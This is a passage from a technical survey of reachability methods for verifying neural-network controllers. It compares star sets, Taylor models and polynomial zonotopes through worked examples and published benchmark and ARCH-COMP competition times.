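Both also need linear programs for exact bounds. The controller in the cruise-control benchmark has five layers of 20 neurons, so computing two bounds per neuron takes 200 linear programs per control period, or 10,000 over the whole run. Tran and colleagues reduce this number in NNV with the ImageStars method, which computes exact ranges only for neurons that might be unstable. NNV also offers a looser method, the relaxed star. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026) states that the relaxed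 star contains the approximate star, which contains the exact one. A parameter controls the extra looseness, and when it is zero, the relaxed star equals the approximate one.

### Taylor models and polynomial zonotopes

A Taylor model consists of a polynomial p, a box D of values for its variables and an error interval for each coordinate. It represents all points p(z) + e, where z lies in D and e lies in the error intervals. *Risk Assessment for Nonlinear Cyber-Physical Systems under Stealth Attacks* (2024) uses Taylor models to enclose nonlinear dynamics and gives rules for adding and multiplying two models over the same box. To add them, a program adds the polynomials and the error intervals. To multiply them, it multiplies the polynomials and keeps the terms up to a fixed degree, called the order of the model. The new error intervals bound the sum of the dropped terms and all products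 that involve an error.

To convert a Taylor model into a polynomial zonotope, a program rescales the variables to [−1, 1] and turns each coefficient into a dependent generator. The error intervals become independent generators, one per coordinate. Take 1 + 2x + x² with x in [0, 2] and an error in [−0.1, 0.3]. Substituting x = 1 + α gives

4.1 + 4α + α² + 0.2β,

where the centre has moved by 0.1 because the error interval is not symmetric.

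Converting a polynomial zonotope to a Taylor model can lose tightness. The independent generators of a polynomial zonotope form a zonotope, and there can be any number of them, pointing in any direction. A Taylor model has only an interval for each coordinate, so the conversion has to enclose this zonotope in a box. Treating each independent factor as an extra variable of the polynomial avoids the loss, but then each new error adds a variable. *Risk Assessment for Nonlinear Cyber-Physical Systems under Stealth Attacks* converts a zonotope in n dimensions into a Taylor model of order 1 only if at most n generators are not parallel to an axis. The n variables can represent these generators, and the intervals can represent the axis-parallel ones.

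The shape of the error set matters most when the dynamics rotate it. Suppose a two-dimensional state has an error of up to 0.1 in each coordinate, and the plant rotates the state by 45 degrees in every step. Rotating a zonotope rotates its generators, so after eight steps, a full turn, the error set is the same as at the start. Enclosing the error in a box after every step widens it by a factor of √2 each time, so after eight steps the box extends 1.6 in each direction instead of 0.1.

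Taylor-model tools have ways to slow this growth. Verisig 2.0, for example, uses preconditioning, which represents the set in coordinates that fit it better.

A Taylor model's polynomial has a fixed maximum size. With p variables and order κ, each coordinate has at most C(p + κ, κ) coefficients, where C is the binomial coefficient. The quadrotor benchmark has six uncertain initial states, so a model of order 3 needs at most 84 coefficients per coordinate, however long the analysis runs. A polynomial zonotope can gain terms without limit until the program reduces it.

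### One step with each set

The earlier example, with u = −ReLU(x) and the state x starting in [−1, 1], shows how these choices affect the result. A linear plant moves the state to x + u, which lies in [−1, 0]. A second plant moves it to x + u + 0.5x², which lies in [−0.5, 0.5].

| Treatment | Linear plant | Plant with 0.5x² |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact | [−1, 0] | [−0.5, 0.5] |
| Separate ranges for state and input | [−2, 1] | [−2, 1.5] |
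| Zonotope | [−1, 0.5] | [−1, 1] |
| Polynomial zonotope | [−1, 0.25] | [−0.5, 0.75] |
| Polynomial zonotope, bounded by the interval rule | [−1, 0.5] | [−0.75, 0.75] |
| Star set or constrained zonotope with triangle | [−1, 0] | [−1, 0.5] |

The polynomial zonotope uses the quadratic 0.25x² + 0.5x + 0.25 with an error in [−0.25, 0]. With the linear plant, it becomes

−0.125 + 0.5α − 0.25α² − 0.125β,

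which reaches 0.25 at α = 1 and β = −1. The interval rule bounds α and α² separately and loses this gain, so it gives the same range as the plain zonotope.

For the second plant, the polynomial zonotope adds 0.5α² to −0.25α², so the two terms partly cancel. The star set cannot represent x², so the program in this example linearises the plant around zero and adds an independent error in [0, 0.5]. The resulting set can therefore combine x = −1 with an error of 0, even though the quadratic term is not 0 there.

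Neither enclosure contains the other. We can prove that this plant is safe only with the star set if states above 0.6 are unsafe, and only with the polynomial zonotope if states below −0.8 are unsafe.

A Taylor model with the same quadratic gives the same ranges as the polynomial zonotope, because in one dimension an interval and a zonotope are the same thing. The two methods may even use the same quadratic. POLAR, a Taylor-model tool, approximates each neuron by a Bernstein polynomial computed from the function's values at evenly spaced points. For a ReLU on an interval symmetric about zero, the degree-2 Bernstein polynomial is the quadratic that Kochdumper and colleagues derived from their three conditions.

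### How the balance shifts with the input range

The area an approximation encloses around the ReLU's graph is a rough measure of how loose the approximation is. In their 2026 work on recurrent networks, Zhang and Xu rank the ReLU neurons of all layers by triangle area and represent those with the largest areas exactly.

| Input interval | Triangle | Quadratic from the three conditions | Quadratic by regression |
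| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| [−1, 1] | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| [−1, 3] | 1.5 | 2.08 | 1.7 |
| [−1, 9] | 4.5 | 18.7 | 7.9 |

On the symmetric interval, the quadratics are at least as tight as the triangle. As the interval becomes more lopsided, the triangle becomes clearly tighter. A program that uses polynomial zonotopes can then switch to a linear fit, but the linear band has twice the area of the triangle.

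These areas describe a single neuron. In a network, polynomial zonotopes can recover some of the loss when terms with shared factors cancel.

### Three random networks

Kochdumper and colleagues compared the sets on networks with random weights, two inputs, two outputs and one hidden layer of 50 neurons. They took inputs from the square [−1, 1] × [−1, 1] and plotted the enclosures together with the exact outputs for a ReLU, a sigmoid and a tanh network.

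The zonotopes and star sets gave convex enclosures, while the polynomial zonotopes followed the bends in the exact sets and were tighter. The Taylor models, which were used only for the sigmoid and tanh networks, also followed the bends but less closely. The paper gives two reasons for this. A polynomial zonotope encloses its errors in a zonotope, which avoids the rapid growth of a Taylor model's error intervals, and regression usually fits better than a Taylor expansion.

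The second reason probably matters more in this test. With one hidden layer, the errors pass through only one weight matrix before they reach the output, so they can't build up much. A box around a nearly round error set has only about 27% more area than the set itself, whereas the Taylor expansion of tanh on [−1, 1] has an error band more than four times as wide as that of the regression fit. A Taylor-model tool that used regression might therefore be nearly as tight as polynomial zonotopes here.

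The comparison is also limited to plots for three small networks, without areas or computation times. It includes star sets only for the ReLU network because the version used handles only ReLU, although NNV also has star methods for sigmoid and tanh.

### Published closed-loop times

Kochdumper and colleagues also compared their closed-loop verification times with those of six other tools. Two of these tools, Verisig 2.0 and POLAR, use Taylor models for controllers with sigmoid and tanh activations. Benchmarks B1 to B5 are small systems with two or three states. The table gives times in seconds.

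| Benchmark | Activation | Verisig 2.0 | POLAR | Polynomial zonotopes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B1 | sigmoid | 49 | 23 | 2 |
| B1 | tanh | 48 | 25 | 8 |
| B2 | sigmoid | 8 | 10 | 1 |
| B2 | tanh | failed | 3 | failed |
| B3 | sigmoid | 47 | 37 | 3 |
| B3 | tanh | 43 | 38 | 3 |
| B4 | sigmoid | 12 | 4 | 1 |
| B4 | tanh | 11 | 4 | 1 |
| B5 | sigmoid | 1,063 | 25 | 2 |
| B5 | tanh | 168 | 31 | 2 |
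| Cruise control | tanh | 1,512 | 312 | 2 |

For ReLU controllers, the competitors were Sherlock, which approximates the whole network by one polynomial, and JuliaReach, which encloses the network's outputs in zonotopes and the plant's states in Taylor models. On the unicycle benchmark, Sherlock took 526 seconds, JuliaReach 93 and polynomial zonotopes 3. On an airplane model with 12 states, Sherlock failed, JuliaReach took 29 seconds and polynomial zonotopes took 7. JuliaReach was faster than polynomial zonotopes on the cruise controller, taking 1 second instead of 2, and all three took 1 second for a single pendulum.

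Kochdumper and colleagues attribute JuliaReach's longer computation times to the conversion between sets. JuliaReach loses some of the links between variables when it encloses a Taylor model in a zonotope. They attribute the longer times of Verisig 2.0 and POLAR to growing error intervals.

They took the other tools' times from earlier publications, including *POLAR* (2021), so that each tool would run with settings chosen by its own developers. The times therefore come from different computers, so a factor of two means little. The factor of 156 between POLAR and polynomial zonotopes on the cruise controller, however, is too large for hardware alone to explain. Polynomial zonotopes were faster on most benchmarks, but this does not mean they are tighter on all of them, since they failed on B2 with tanh, which POLAR solved in 3 seconds.

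*POLAR-Express* (2023), a paper on POLAR's successor, reached a different conclusion. It found CORA about as fast and tight as POLAR-Express on some benchmarks, but reported soundness problems with CORA on two others, B5 and a quadrotor. A soundness problem is more serious than a loose enclosure because the program could prove a false claim. The paper comes from CORA's competitors, and the table above comes from developers of polynomial zonotopes.

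The Taylor-model tools Verisig 2.0 and POLAR-Express produced nearly the same sets on low-dimensional benchmarks, though Verisig 2.0 took much longer. On higher-dimensional benchmarks, Verisig 2.0 either had much larger errors or completed fewer steps than POLAR-Express.

### The 2025 and 2026 competitions

Sasaki and colleagues report the yearly competition's 2026 results for CORA, JuliaReach and CROWN-Reach. NNV, the main tool based on star sets, did not take part that year, so its results come from Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*. The competition used the same 12 benchmarks and the same hardware for all tools in both years. This comparison omits immrax, the fourth tool of 2026, because it lets the controller act continuously.

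| Tool | Network | Plant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CORA | Polynomial zonotopes | CORA's own algorithms |
| CROWN-Reach | Linear lower and upper bounds | Taylor models |
| JuliaReach | Zonotopes | Taylor models |
| NNV | Star sets | CORA's algorithms for nonlinear plants |

None of these tools passes Taylor models through the network, so the competition does not compare Taylor models with polynomial zonotopes at that step. It tests constrained zonotopes in a closed loop only indirectly, through NNV's star sets.

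The next table gives times in seconds for benchmarks that at least one of these tools verified, plus the docking benchmark. The number in brackets shows how many parts the developers split the initial set into, where the results give one.

| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | NNV (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cruise control | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 | 26.8 |
| TORA, ReLU | 9.0 | 2.9 (12) | 65.6 (240) | 25.0 |
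| TORA, sigmoid | 4.7 | 7.1 | 0.1 | 118.3 (384) |
| TORA, tanh | 2.4 | 5.9 | 0.1 | 63.5 (768) |
| Unicycle | 8.0 | 10.5 | 7.1 (21) | unknown |
| Single pendulum | 4.1 | 0.6 | 4.1 (12) | 99.5 (1,400) |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | unknown | 67.3 (225) | 824.7 (72) | unknown |
| Attitude control | 5.2 | 3.2 | 7.2 | unknown |
| Quadrotor | 33.4 | 3,465.8 (1,024) | unknown | unknown |
| Navigation, standard controller | 411.6 (split recursively) | 134.9 (640) | unknown | unknown |
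| Navigation, robust controller | 2.3 | 22.5 (25) | 7.6 | 405.3 (split, number not given) |
| CartPole | 227.2 (smaller initial set) | unknown | no result | unknown |
| Spacecraft docking | unknown | no result | unknown | unknown |

The "balancing" benchmark that CROWN-Reach's results list as undecided is probably CartPole. The table leaves out the aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark, for which CORA and JuliaReach needed custom programs. It also leaves out two systems that violate their specifications, an airplane and the double pendulum with its more robust controller. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach each found both violations in under seven seconds.

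### How much the times depend on more than the sets

A tool's code and settings can greatly affect its running time, even when it uses the same types of sets. On TORA with the ReLU controller, JuliaReach took 1,491 seconds in 2023, according to Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2023), in *ARCH-COMP23 Category Report*. It took 232 seconds in 2025 and 66 in 2026, with the same types of sets and the same 240 parts each time. Its developers chose lower Taylor orders and a looser tolerance between 2023 and 2025, then kept those settings but rewrote the Taylor-model libraries between 2025 and 2026. Together, these changes made JuliaReach more than 20 times faster. NNV's time for TORA with the sigmoid controller fell even more, from 4,074 seconds in 2023 to 118 in 2025.

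The developers tune their own tools by hand for each benchmark and also write the competition reports. The submitted code is public, which makes errors easier to find, but no independent group checks whether the tools got equally good settings. CORA and NNV run in MATLAB and JuliaReach runs in Julia, and Sasaki and colleagues warn readers to take the speed of the language into account. They also state that the competition is not meant to rank the tools.

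The times may not cover the same work. In 2023, CORA took 12.7 seconds in total on the unicycle, including 5.7 seconds of random simulations before the proof. If CORA's 2026 times also include simulations, they overstate the time needed to compute its sets.

Differences of a few seconds are therefore weak evidence about the representations. The number of parts is more informative because it shows how large a set each tool could handle at once. However, it also depends on the plant algorithm and on how hard the developers tried to avoid splitting.

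### Where polynomial terms helped

Polynomial zonotopes have their clearest advantage on the quadrotor. CORA verified it in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach split the initial set into 1,024 parts and took 3,466 seconds, about 100 times as long, even though it analysed the parts in parallel. JuliaReach could not verify the full initial set. It succeeded only after its developers cut the range of each of the six uncertain states to a hundredth of its width, leaving a trillionth of the set's original volume.

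In the 2023 competition, as in Ladner and Althoff's test, CORA could not verify the quadrotor with linear fits alone. CROWN-Reach also encloses the network with linear functions, and it needed splitting to compensate. These results suggest that CORA's success on this benchmark depends on the higher-degree fits and not on its plant algorithm alone.

The results for TORA with the ReLU controller support the same conclusion, but less strongly. JuliaReach's developers needed 240 parts to control the approximation error, and CROWN-Reach used 12. Sasaki and colleagues mention no splitting for CORA. CROWN-Reach was still the fastest, because analysing 12 parts in parallel takes little time.

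For the sigmoid and tanh controllers, JuliaReach needed no splitting and was at least 20 times faster than CORA. Plain zonotopes were tight enough for the network on these benchmarks, so the extra terms of a polynomial zonotope brought no visible benefit. The same was true for the cruise controller.

Star sets performed worse in the competition than the one-step example might suggest. NNV split the two-dimensional initial set of the single pendulum into 1,400 parts, and it could not decide the unicycle, attitude-control and quadrotor benchmarks. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues attribute these results to the looseness of the approach. The triangle relaxation is unlikely to be the only reason, because it is tighter for a single ReLU than JuliaReach's zonotopes. NNV also has to combine its star sets with CORA's algorithms for nonlinear plants, and this step may lose dependencies between state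 and input. The competition did not test the two effects separately.

### Where CORA had trouble

CORA could not decide the double pendulum with the less robust controller. CROWN-Reach verified it in 67 seconds with the set split into 225 parts, and JuliaReach in about 14 minutes with 72 parts. CORA stopped after 5.6 seconds, and Sasaki and colleagues do not mention trying to split the set. The result therefore shows that a single polynomial zonotope was too loose with the chosen settings, but CORA might still have solved the problem with splitting.

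None of the tools verified the docking benchmark, in which a spacecraft must keep its speed below a limit that depends on its distance from another spacecraft. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to this nonlinear specification:

speed ≤ 0.2 + 0.002054 · distance.

Some states in the initial set are already close to the speed limit. At the set's nearest corner, both position coordinates are 70 metres, so the limit is 0.403 metres per second. Both velocity components can be 0.28, which gives a speed of 0.396 and a margin of less than 2% of the limit. JuliaReach proved the specification after its developers halved the range of the velocities, which raises the smallest initial margin to about 0.2 metres per second. CORA has the further problem that its enclosure grows rapidly.

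In the CartPole benchmark, the network acts every 0.02 seconds for ten seconds, or 500 times. In the last two seconds, the position and the angle must stay within 0.001 of zero, a hundredth of their initial range. Each period can add new approximation errors, and the controller has to shrink these errors faster than they build up. CORA was the only tool that verified the benchmark, and it did so only for the reduced initial set.

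In the navigation task, the choice of controller affected the difficulty of verification more than the choice of tool. CORA took 412 seconds for the standard controller and 2.3 seconds for the robust controller, which was trained on sets of inputs, a factor of about 180. CROWN-Reach needed 640 parts for the standard controller and 25 for the robust one. JuliaReach and NNV could verify only the robust controller.

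CROWN-Reach was three times as fast as CORA on the standard controller, where CORA had to split. CROWN-Reach relies on analysing many parts in parallel, so splitting slows it down less. CORA apparently needed no splitting on the robust controller, and there it was ten times as fast as CROWN-Reach.
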